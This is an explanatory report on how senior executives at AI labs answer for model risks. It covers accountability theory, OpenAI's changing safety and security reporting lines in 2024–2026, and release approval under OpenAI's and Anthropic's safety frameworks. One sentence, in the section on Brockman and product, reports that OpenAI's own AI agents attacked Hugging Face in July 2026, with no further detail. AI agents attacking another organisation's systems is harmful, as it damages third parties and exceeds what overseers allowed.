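# Individual and collective accountability of senior executives at AI labs

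## What does it mean for executives to answer alone or together?

An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or a division of one that trains large general-purpose AI models and offers them to the public. Each lab has a chief executive and a small group of senior executives who run research, safety, security, product and sales. Some are direct reports, meaning that their immediate superior is the chief executive, while others report to the chief executive through someone else. An executive's reporting line, the chain of superiors above them, matters because those superiors set the executive's goals, budget, pay and tenure.

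When a lab releases a model that harms people, someone inside the lab may have to answer for it. Under individual accountability, one named person answers for a defined area of work. Under collective accountability, every member of a defined group answers for the outcome, regardless of whose area it arose in. Both ideas are much older than AI, and both have known defects.

The executives want different things. The head of research runs the training of new models and usually gets credit when they are more capable than the last ones. The head of product turns models into things people use, and does well by shipping on time and gaining users, while the head of revenue is responsible for sales. The head of safety looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in the models and works on safeguards, and the head of security protects the company's systems and service from intruders and criminals.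 Success in safety and security mostly means that something bad did not happen, which is hard to show at a pay review. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a criticism from the literature on banks that companies have historically given the people who take risks reasons to choose profit when it conflicts with lowering risk. It is a reasonable guess that this also applies to the heads of product and revenue at a lab.

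### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often little more than praise for an organisation that behaves well.

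At a lab, the head of security is an actor, and her forum might be the chief executive, the board of directors or a regulator. She answers for her remit, the area of work the company has given her. The consequences might be a lost bonus, dismissal or a fine, but also praise and promotion, since Bovens chose the neutral word "consequences" partly to leave room for rewards.

An arrangement that lacks any of these parts falls short of accountability. A lab that publishes a long report on its model's risks is being transparent, but Bovens would not call that accountability unless a particular body can question the people behind the report and act on their replies. Scholars disagree about whether the threat of consequences should be part of the definition. Bovens thinks it should, because even an unused threat separates an executive who has to account for herself from one who volunteers information.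 The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Public auditors, for example, expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator of AI models could stand in the same position towards a lab's board.

Accountability in this sense concerns things already done. But most of its value for safety comes from executives anticipating it, because one who expects hard questions in June may decide differently in March. Bovens accepts this but distinguishes accountability from control, which also includes direct orders, budgets and financial incentives.

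Being responsible for a task is different from being accountable for it. An engineer who tests a safeguard may answer only to his manager, while the head of security may have to explain why the test failed even though she had no part in it. Executives can delegate tasks, but they still have to answer for the decision to delegate.

Legal liability is only one form of accountability. Bovens lists five kinds of forum: courts, political bodies, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the wider public with its interest groups. He considers legal accountability the least ambiguous because judges apply detailed standards. But an executive can lose her job over a decision that broke no law, and a company can pay damages when no single executive did anything unlawful. The forums also judge by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, so investors may welcome an early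 release that a regulator strongly objects to.

### One release under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a lab has announced that it will release a new model on 1 March. In late February the head of security asks for a three-week delay because her team has not finished testing the account checks that keep known criminal groups off the service. The head of product holds the decision right over releases, meaning he can approve, delay or stop them, and he keeps the date. The chief executive hears about the disagreement and lets the date stand. In April a criminal group that the checks should have caught uses the model to break into several hospitals' computer systems.

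If the lab gives every area one named owner, who answers for a failure depends on how the lab divided responsibilities. If the head of product owns release decisions, he answers for shipping with untested checks, and the head of security answers for the tests running late. But if the lab made her responsible for "the security of the service" and gave her no power over dates, she answers for the break-ins, even though she asked for the one thing that might have prevented them. Named owners need decision rights that match their remit, or they become scapegoats. Dividing responsibilities can also leave gaps. Schuett describes two teams that each wrongly assume the other is handling a risk, and a list of owners doesn't cover a danger that no one put on it.

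Bovens regards individual accountability as morally the most adequate kind. His example is a doctor before a disciplinary tribunal, which tries to establish what that doctor did, regardless of rank. A named owner at a company is in a slightly different position because she answers for her whole area, including the mistakes of people who work for her. Accountability is therefore individual between areas and hierarchical within each one.

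Joint accountability puts two or more named people under the same duty, and each of them answers for all of it. For example, the heads of product and security might both have a duty to ensure that no model is released until the account checks have passed their tests. If a model is released before then and hospitals are harmed, both executives answer for it. The head of product can't excuse himself by saying that account checks were the security head's job. Nor is it enough for the head of security to have asked for a delay, because the duty required her to refuse to sign or go to the board. An executive in her position could reasonably want a veto before accepting such a duty.

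Schuett advises against splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives, mainly because a split can dilute it. That objection is strongest when each executive is responsible for only a part, whereas joint accountability makes each responsible for the whole, at least on paper. The experiments on shared responsibility bear on whether two people who are each fully responsible also feel that way.

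Under collective accountability, every member of the executive team answers for the break-ins, including the head of revenue, who never heard about the request for a delay. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions. He points to the fraud affair at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, where it mattered greatly whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the finance head who condoned them, or a statistician processing data. He accepts collective accountability for small bodies whose members act as colleagues, such as some government cabinets.

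A lab's executive team is small enough to answer together. In the invented case, though, the dispute never came before the team, so most of its members had no chance to object. A lab that wanted its executives to answer together would have to bring contested releases to all of them. The main attraction of collective accountability is that it would give the head of revenue a personal reason to ask about account checks.

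In the oldest arrangement, the chief executive answers for everything. The board or a regulator questions the chief executive alone, and the chief executive then questions the two heads in private. Bovens calls this "one for all". Outsiders like it because they do not have to work out who said what in February. But it also lets everyone else hide behind the chief executive, who may be blamed out of proportion to anything they did. In the hospital case, the chief executive let the date stand, so judging the head of product for keeping it would mean judging a decision they took part in. Only a forum above the chief executive, normally the board, can judge that decision fairly.

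A lab can combine these. For example, the chief executive may answer to the board for everything while named owners answer to the chief executive, with an added joint duty for releases. The company itself may also pay a fine or damages under any of the four. Bovens counts this corporate accountability as a separate strategy, which is useful because a court then does not have to decide who did what. The company still has to work that out when it decides whom to dismiss and what to change.

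### The problem of many hands

At least four people contributed to the hospital break-ins before any criminal was involved. An engineer ran late, the head of security asked for more time and then gave way, the head of product kept the date, and the chief executive stayed out of it. Each can fairly put some of the blame on the other three. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought the usual answers, which assign responsibility by hierarchy or to the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to examine each person separately.

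*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) also applied the argument to companies and set out the test in more detail. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their action or failure to act was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many familiar excuses fail this test. The head of product might say that if he had not kept the date, the chief executive would have. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone involved, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no one else's action had been enough to bring the outcome about. Rival labs could offer the same excuse about one another, and the same reply would apply.

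Ignorance excuses executives only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Even if the chief executive had never heard of the dispute, that alone would not be enough to excuse them. Thompson argues that when people have strong incentives to finish fast, a competent executive should expect someone to compromise safety, even without being able to foresee who or how. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant, and in this case one of them was a three-week delay.

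Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Only a few people at the lab could be responsible for releasing a model with untested account checks, whereas nobody there carried out the hospital break-in.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the method has a limit. A late test, a lost argument and a date kept are ordinary office failings, and the harm is far larger than their sum. So he turns from the outcome to the design of the organisation and asks who set up, or left in place, a process in which a security objection could go no further than the person responsible for the schedule. He would give particular people the job of monitoring the structure and changing it, or recommending changes, so that next time there is someone to blame if they neglected it. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information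 about a company comes from friends inside it. Thompson admits that his remedy for the problem of many hands involves adding more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

One of Thompson's case studies is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations, because readers cannot tell which offices to redesign when the fault identified is a general failure of imagination. The commission did propose a single intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordination. Congress created the post, but the director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff, which left the director in much the same position as the head of security with no say over dates.

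Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one government agency was responsible for both encouraging drilling and making it safe, and it tended to put drilling ahead of safety. The government later split the agency into three. A lab executive who is responsible for both the date of a release and its safety is in a similar position. There was also confusion on the rig itself, where workers did not know who was in charge when the explosion happened.

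With AI, the problem of many hands extends outside the company. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to machine learning, where work passes through many steps, from framing a problem to monitoring a finished model, and the most visible cause of a harm is often far from where someone made the decision. In the hospital case, the visible causes are a criminal group and a faulty check, and the decision was about a date. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, lists designers, deployers and users among the people who may share responsibility for a harm. It also cites research suggesting that companies may introduce the problem into their supply chains on purpose. The same could happen inside a company, where an unclear division of duties can suit everybody until something goes wrong, though this is speculation.

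### The three lines model

Large companies already have a standard way of giving many people distinct duties over the same risk, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the model, revised it in 2020. In the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, people in first-line roles provide the products and manage the risks that come with them. People in second-line roles bring expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it; the IIA counts compliance and IT security here. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on how well the other two are working. Management remains responsible for managing risk. A newer version dates from 8 July 2026, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* page confirms that internal audit is still the independent third line.

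Schuett applied this to an AI company. The executives who run research and product development would have final responsibility for managing AI risk. A chief risk officer would be the single point of accountability for the risk management process, and an internal audit team would report to the board. Heads of safety fit this scheme badly. They could do second-line work, but Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and he leaned against giving them the role. Many heads of safety also build the safeguards that someone then has to check. The IIA considers second-line staff who set limits and make decisions about risk themselves to be part of management.

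In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports the complaint that it creates a false sense of security, because no one is really in charge when several people are. In the hospital case, the head of product would hold the first-line role and the head of security the second-line role, which she fulfilled when she challenged the date. The model doesn't specify who prevails when a second-line executive wants to wait and a first-line executive wants to ship.

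## Who reports to whom at the leading AI labs?

When two executives disagree about a release, the argument usually goes to the first superior they share. In the hospital case this was the chief executive. If the heads of product and security had both worked for a president instead, the president could have settled the matter, and the chief executive might not have heard about the untested account checks until April. So the reporting line affects who hears an objection, and whether that person has something to lose by accepting it.

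Labs can be compared by how many executives stand between the head of safety and the chief executive, and by what else those executives are responsible for. The number alone doesn't prove much. OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, according to The Information's org chart of OpenAI (2026), so a head of safety three steps from the top is still very senior there. The goals of the executives in between matter at least as much as their number.

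Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's structure comes from staff memos that reporters have seen. This information is incomplete, and the company reorganises often.

### OpenAI's safety leaders, 2024 to early 2026

In early 2024, several people led parts of OpenAI's safety work. Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever ran the Superalignment team, which studied how to safely build AI smarter than humans. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran Preparedness, a team he had set up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. Lilian Weng led safety systems, whose later work included aligning OpenAI's models.

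Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team and moved its researchers into the general research organisation. This started an argument that the company would have again two years later. In Aaron Holmes's article for The Information, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), several safety experts said that keeping the team separate might have been the real mistake, because separation can set safety researchers and other researchers against each other. Holmes also thought critics had good reason for doubt, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman, the chief executive.

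That same month Altman announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, with himself among its leaders, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Its other members included three directors and five staff members, whom Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, identified as Mądry, Weng, the alignment lead John Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Any of them who thought Altman was wrong about a risk would have had to say so in front of him. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a director and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee, and that Altman was no longer on it. By April 2025 only two of the five staff members, Knight and Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

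OpenAI has changed its head of preparedness several times. In July 2024 it moved Mądry to a research job on reasoning. It told staff that this was a bigger role, but *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry* (2024), in The Information, cites a person who saw the announcement and said the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and held the job for about nine months before he became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and gave governance, including judgements about which safeguards a model needs, to an internal Safety Advisory Group under Sandhini Agarwal. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, and he held the job for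 about five months.

Leadership of the safety systems group was more stable. Weng left in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, ran the group until July 2026.

Short tenures make it harder to hold individual executives accountable. A decision about which dangers to test for may only prove wrong a year or more later, and by then the executive who made it has moved to another role or employer. A successor can explain what the company did but can't fairly be blamed for it. One-year terms create the same problem by design, although they also make it harder for one person to get too comfortable in the role.

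It is unclear how many superiors stood between these people and Altman in 2024 and 2025. Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026, which suggests that by the end of 2025 there was nobody in between. If so, he was the first common superior of safety, security, research and product, and a serious dispute between any two of them would have reached him.

### Altman hands over safety and security

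Altman told staff about the change on 24 March 2026. The Information reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities* (2026) that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president and a fellow co-founder. Both names come from *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting on Intelligibberish, a small news site.

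Altman's reason for wanting fewer people reporting to him does not explain why he put safety under the head of research. He could have given it to the president along with security, or to a new executive who was not responsible for training models.

The change put one executive, Chen, between Heidecke and Altman, assuming that Heidecke reported directly to Chen and that Chen reported directly to Altman, as a chief research officer normally would. Chen was now responsible both for making models more capable and for finding out what was wrong with them, and those goals can conflict.

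Commercial work was still separate, with Fidji Simo in charge of OpenAI's products. Her title changed that month from chief executive of applications to head of "AGI deployment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). For about ten days, safety, security and product each had a different executive under Altman, and a disagreement between any two of these areas would still have gone to him.

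### Brockman takes over product

In early April 2026 Simo went on medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), citing an internal memo, reported that Brockman took over the product organisation. Three executives divided business and operations: Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer; Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer; and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Brad Lightcap, until then chief operating officer, moved to special projects and reported directly to Altman.

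The cover arrangement soon became permanent. By May, Brockman officially led all product work, according to AI Productivity, a small industry site. Simo gave up her job in July because of her illness and stayed on as an adviser. OpenAI didn't plan to replace her, and Brockman also took charge of go-to-market strategy, meaning how the company sells and to whom. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a CNBC report that called him the "new second-in-command". Fortune (2024) reported that he had been on sabbatical two years earlier.

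It is unclear whether security still reported to Brockman, as head of product, after April 2026. The Axios account of the April memo is detailed enough to cover the marketing chief's temporary replacement, but it doesn't mention security, and neither do the July reports of Brockman's wider role. He may have kept security, since a memo about Simo's work had no reason to list his existing responsibilities, or someone else may have quietly taken it over. In September, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) debated with him whether OpenAI had taken security seriously enough. This is weak evidence that he was still in charge of it, because an interviewer would put that question to any president of the company.

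If Brockman kept both areas, a head of security who wanted to delay a launch had to ask the person responsible for launching on time. That would be worse than the hospital case, where the chief executive at least heard about the dispute. But the arrangement could also help, because an executive who answers for both product and security can't blame a break-in on another department and has a personal reason to get the balance right. This only works if whoever judges Brockman asks about security as insistently as about sales.

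The published accounts also don't make clear which executive was accountable for security at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

### Safety moves under Mia Glaese

On 10 July 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Zeff had seen a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

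If The Information was right about March, safety had already been under Chen for more than three months when news coverage presented the July change as the moment safety moved under research. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) called it the second such move in less than two years. The July change put another executive between the head of safety systems and Altman. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (2026), so there were now two executives in between, compared with one in the spring and probably none in the winter.

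As far as published accounts show, no executive who works only on safety now reports to Chen or to Altman. Glaese could be counted as the head of safety, since the word is in her title, and then only Chen would stand between the head of safety and Altman, as before. But Glaese's job also includes research, whereas Heidecke ran only safety.

The merger also changed who settles disputes. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of tests and a research manager under Glaese disagrees, Glaese can decide. If the disagreement is with a research team outside Glaese's area, Chen can decide. Neither dispute has to reach Altman. A dispute between safety and product would have to go to him if Chen and Brockman could not agree, because he is the only superior they share. In this respect, safety may have kept more independence from the commercial side than security did.

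Three weeks later OpenAI rearranged preparedness too. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told TNW that the Preparedness team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that the two sides agreed about the arrangement but disagreed about whether it meant the team had been disbanded.

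Three executives, Jain, Glaese and Chen, sit between these specialist leaders and Altman. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

TNW objected that after the change no single team had the whole picture, and that regulators and reporters could no longer point to one team that owned the judgement about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's reply weakens this objection somewhat, because it names one person, Jain. If the leaders for cybersecurity and biology each assume that the other is covering a danger that falls between their areas, she answers for the gap. But OpenAI had not named her in this role before and did so only to dispute a news story, which is less reassuring because a named owner is of little use to regulators and reporters who don't know who she is.

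TNW also made a reasonable case for spreading the work out. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and its members may be too far from the models to understand them. OpenAI had already divided preparedness among several teams by April 2025, before it hired Scandinaro to lead it again. The company has now tried both arrangements and has not settled on either.

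### Chen's argument and the critics'

Chen gave two related reasons for the July merger. He told staff in a memo that coordinating safety work had become harder because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster. In a statement to WIRED, he added that safety should be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

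This is a serious argument. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. A safety team that works beside the researchers may notice this in the second month of training, when it is still easy to change the training data or start on safeguards. A team that first sees the model two weeks before launch can only approve it or ask for a delay, and by then everyone has plans that depend on the launch date.

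Critics responded, according to TNW, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product than one that reports directly to top leadership. The safety staff now report to people whose work they are supposed to judge. Chen and Glaese influence the safety staff's pay, budgets and promotions, and both are also responsible for finishing models.

Chen is mostly talking about how early the safety team learns of a problem, while the critics are mostly talking about what it can do afterwards. Learning early is not much help if the boss then says no, but a team with the power to refuse still needs to hear about the problem in time. Chen's remark about speed also supports the critics, because with faster releases, requests for extra testing will more often set back the research side.

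In theory, a lab's safety researchers could sit with the research teams every day while somebody outside research decided their pay and heard their objections. OpenAI's board committee already provides part of this. It can delay releases and had formally asked for a delay twice, according to testimony by Kolter quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring. But a board committee meets only from time to time and doesn't set staff bonuses.

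The merger helps accountability because Chen can't plead ignorance. When research and safety are separate, the head of research can say that finding dangers was the safety team's job. Chen now runs both, so a dangerous release is his failure whichever team made the mistake. But the merger also carries the risk Thompson saw in the offshore drilling agency, that people with two duties tend to favour the one that gets them noticed. For a chief research officer, that is likely to be the next model.

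### More departures, and changes since October

OpenAI also lost leaders outside safety. By mid-August 2026, twelve executives had left the company that year, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cited. They included Lightcap and Dresser as well as Heidecke. Joshua Achiam, who had led the six-person Mission Alignment team until OpenAI closed it in February and had then been "chief futurist" for five months, also left. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year.

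The reasons for these changes vary. Simo was ill, and so was Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, who stepped down in April to recover from cancer. Lightcap wanted to start something new. Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), attributed the recent changes more to strategy, as OpenAI prepared to list its shares, than to the usual competition for AI talent. One of its sources called them an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. OpenAI described the preparedness change as streamlining. As a result of the changes, the heads of sales and of safety systems, who should argue with each other about releases, were both new to their jobs at the same time, though none of this shows that the company was singling out safety people.

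Dresser's exit also shows that Brockman could, in Bovens's terms, impose consequences on the head of sales. In August, after Dresser had been chief revenue officer for eight months, Brockman phoned her to say her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* (2026). Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, replaced her.

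Brockman's area has grown further since October. Sachin Katti, the head of computing infrastructure, announced that he would leave on 15 November, and his successor, Uday Ruddarraju, reports directly to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). This could matter to the safety teams, because computing power is a large part of any AI research budget. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but the team never received that share, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete. Safety researchers who want more computing power may now depend partly on Brockman, who also has products to run, though it's unclear how OpenAI divides it between teams.

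In November OpenAI broke up its robotics team. The research went to Chen, and the applied work and hardware went to Brockman's organisation, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* (2026). So the division of responsibility at the top had not changed since July, with Chen in charge of research and Brockman in charge of nearly everything that turns research into revenue.

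David Robinson also left in the autumn. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* (2026) describes his work on safety transparency, including the documents that the company publishes about each model's risks, though some headlines called him OpenAI's safety lead. Jain was already head of safety, so Robinson's exit did not change the reporting line above the safety teams. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026), which did not change that line either.

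### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic filed to list its shares on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will together control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

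A president normally reports to the chief executive, who answers to the board. If Anthropic follows that custom, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela each answer to the other in some capacity, because he is chief executive and she is both president and chair of the board. An executive who lost an argument with him and appealed to the chair would be appealing to his sister and closest colleague. The main protection against this is the board majority chosen by the trust, since the founders don't choose those directors. OpenAI's board looks more conventional. Its chair, Bret Taylor, is a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and in July 2026 Altman was the only OpenAI executive among its eight members.

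The founders share power through their votes, but voting together does not make any of them answerable for another's area of work. Lower in the hierarchy, it is not established whom Anthropic's heads of safety and security report to, or whether either of them shares a superior ranking below the chief executive with the head of product.

The reporting lines for safety and security at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are not established either, though the companies may well have published parts of them. For some of these companies, it isn't even obvious who should count as the top of the reporting line. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so a head of safety there could report directly to the head of the lab and still be two levels below the executive who answers for the whole business. Meta and Microsoft also develop AI as part of a much larger business. At any of these three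 companies, the lowest-level executive who oversees both safety and sales might spend most of the week on other things.

| Lab and period | Executives between the safety head and the chief executive | Who could settle a dispute between safety and research | In charge of security | In charge of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2026 | Probably none | Altman | Altman | Simo |
| OpenAI, 24 March to early April 2026 | One: Chen | Chen | Brockman | Simo |
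| OpenAI, April to early July 2026 | One: Chen | Chen | Uncertain, possibly Brockman | Brockman |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | Two: Glaese and Chen | Glaese or Chen | Uncertain, possibly Brockman | Brockman, who also has sales |
| Anthropic | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
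| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

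## Who can release or stop a model, and who can overrule the chief executive?

In the hospital case, the head of security could argue only through her reporting line, so her request for three more weeks went no further than the chief executive. Some labs have set up another route for their most dangerous models. They describe it in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides.

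Suppose the lab's new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, which makes the untested account checks one of its main safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, one person would decide whether to wait for the tests, while Anthropic's rules would leave the decision to two people. Either company's board could step in, but the two boards would hear about the dispute in different ways, and this may matter more than the number of people who sign.

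### OpenAI: one person decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The process applies only to launches that could plausibly reach one of these levels in a way that earlier safeguards don't cover. A dispute over any other launch goes up the ordinary reporting line.

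OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model may have crossed a level, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work. The account checks would belong in the Safeguards Report, since OpenAI's examples of safeguards include verifying customers' identities and stopping banned users from opening new accounts. Whoever wrote the report should disclose that the checks had not passed their tests. Who would write it has been less clear since OpenAI split up its preparedness work in July 2026.

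Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and suggest other conditions. A request for more evidence would easily cover the head of security's three weeks. But the group only advises, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, and OpenAI explicitly says the group cannot "filibuster".

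The framework does not limit whom the chief executive may designate. If Altman chose Brockman, the person deciding whether to wait would also be in charge of product and sales. It is unclear whether Altman has designated anyone.

Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and the chair makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. It is also unclear who has chaired the group since Agarwal left. Outsiders therefore can't tell who advised on a particular release, or how much those advisers depended on the executive they advised.

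OpenAI promises to keep a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. If the group advised a delay and Altman refused, there would be a document to prove it. But if the chair sided with the head of product, the record might contain only the reasons for going ahead. OpenAI does not promise to record dissenting members' views or send them to anyone.

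The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. This is a strong power, and Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice asked for a delay suggests that it gets some use. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the directors when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, so they have to ask or hear about it from someone willing to risk telling them.

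OpenAI later wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its section on responsibility, the document assigns compliance to two companies, one American and one Irish, and risk oversight in the EU to the Irish company's board. It assigns nothing to a named executive, and for release decisions it refers back to the 2025 framework. Senior jobs such as head of safety systems and chief information security officer appear only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. The list also includes the head of preparedness, a job that may now be vacant because Scandinaro has moved to narrower work.

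So one person at OpenAI makes the decision, either the chief executive or the designated person. If a release goes wrong, everybody below that person can truthfully say that they only gave advice.

### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for putting the policy into practice. This officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or release models, check major contracts against the policy, and see that safety work has enough resources.

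Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. They ask colleagues, and usually outside experts, to look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic may do with its models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

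This is close to joint accountability, because two identifiable people make the same decision about the same risk. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. It most naturally means that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, reads it similarly. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts the veto points on major advances among the few commitments in the policy that seemed to matter.

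Under this procedure, the head of security's objection would be part of the internal feedback, so it would reach the directors and trustees even if both executives rejected it. This is the biggest advantage of Anthropic's process over OpenAI's. But the directors would normally see it only after the decision, and Anthropic doesn't produce a Risk Report for each release. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the promise to forward internal feedback is part of the procedure for Risk Reports. A dispute in late February over a 1 March release might not reach the board until May.

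Employees can also report possible violations of the policy, anonymously if they like. At least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director, who could be one of the two Amodeis unless Anthropic has ruled this out elsewhere. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports, substantiated or not. The head of security could use this process if she thought the release broke the policy, but it would help her less if she only thought the release was a bad idea.

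Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024, according to AI Productivity. It is unclear whether Kaplan still has the job, or who can appoint or dismiss the person in it. Kaplan is also the chief science officer and oversees the development of Anthropic's main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If he still holds both jobs, he has the same conflict as Chen at OpenAI, because he approves the risks of models whose development he leads. As a founder, though, he can probably refuse the chief executive with less fear for his career than an executive who joined last year.

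### When the board must approve

The two executives can't always decide alone at Anthropic. They might argue that releasing the hacking model adds little danger because rival labs already sell models that hack just as well. If this argument, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

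This is a sensible place for a check, because any lab can point to a rival and the argument gets easier to make as more labs catch up. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the requirement as applying when the decision is partly based on marginal risk, which is a lower bar than "a major role". The chief executive and the officer would presumably be the first to judge how large a role the argument played, although they would lose the power to decide alone if the requirement applied. Directors who disagreed could object once they received the report.

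OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards without the board's approval if another developer releases a dangerous model that lacks comparable ones. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

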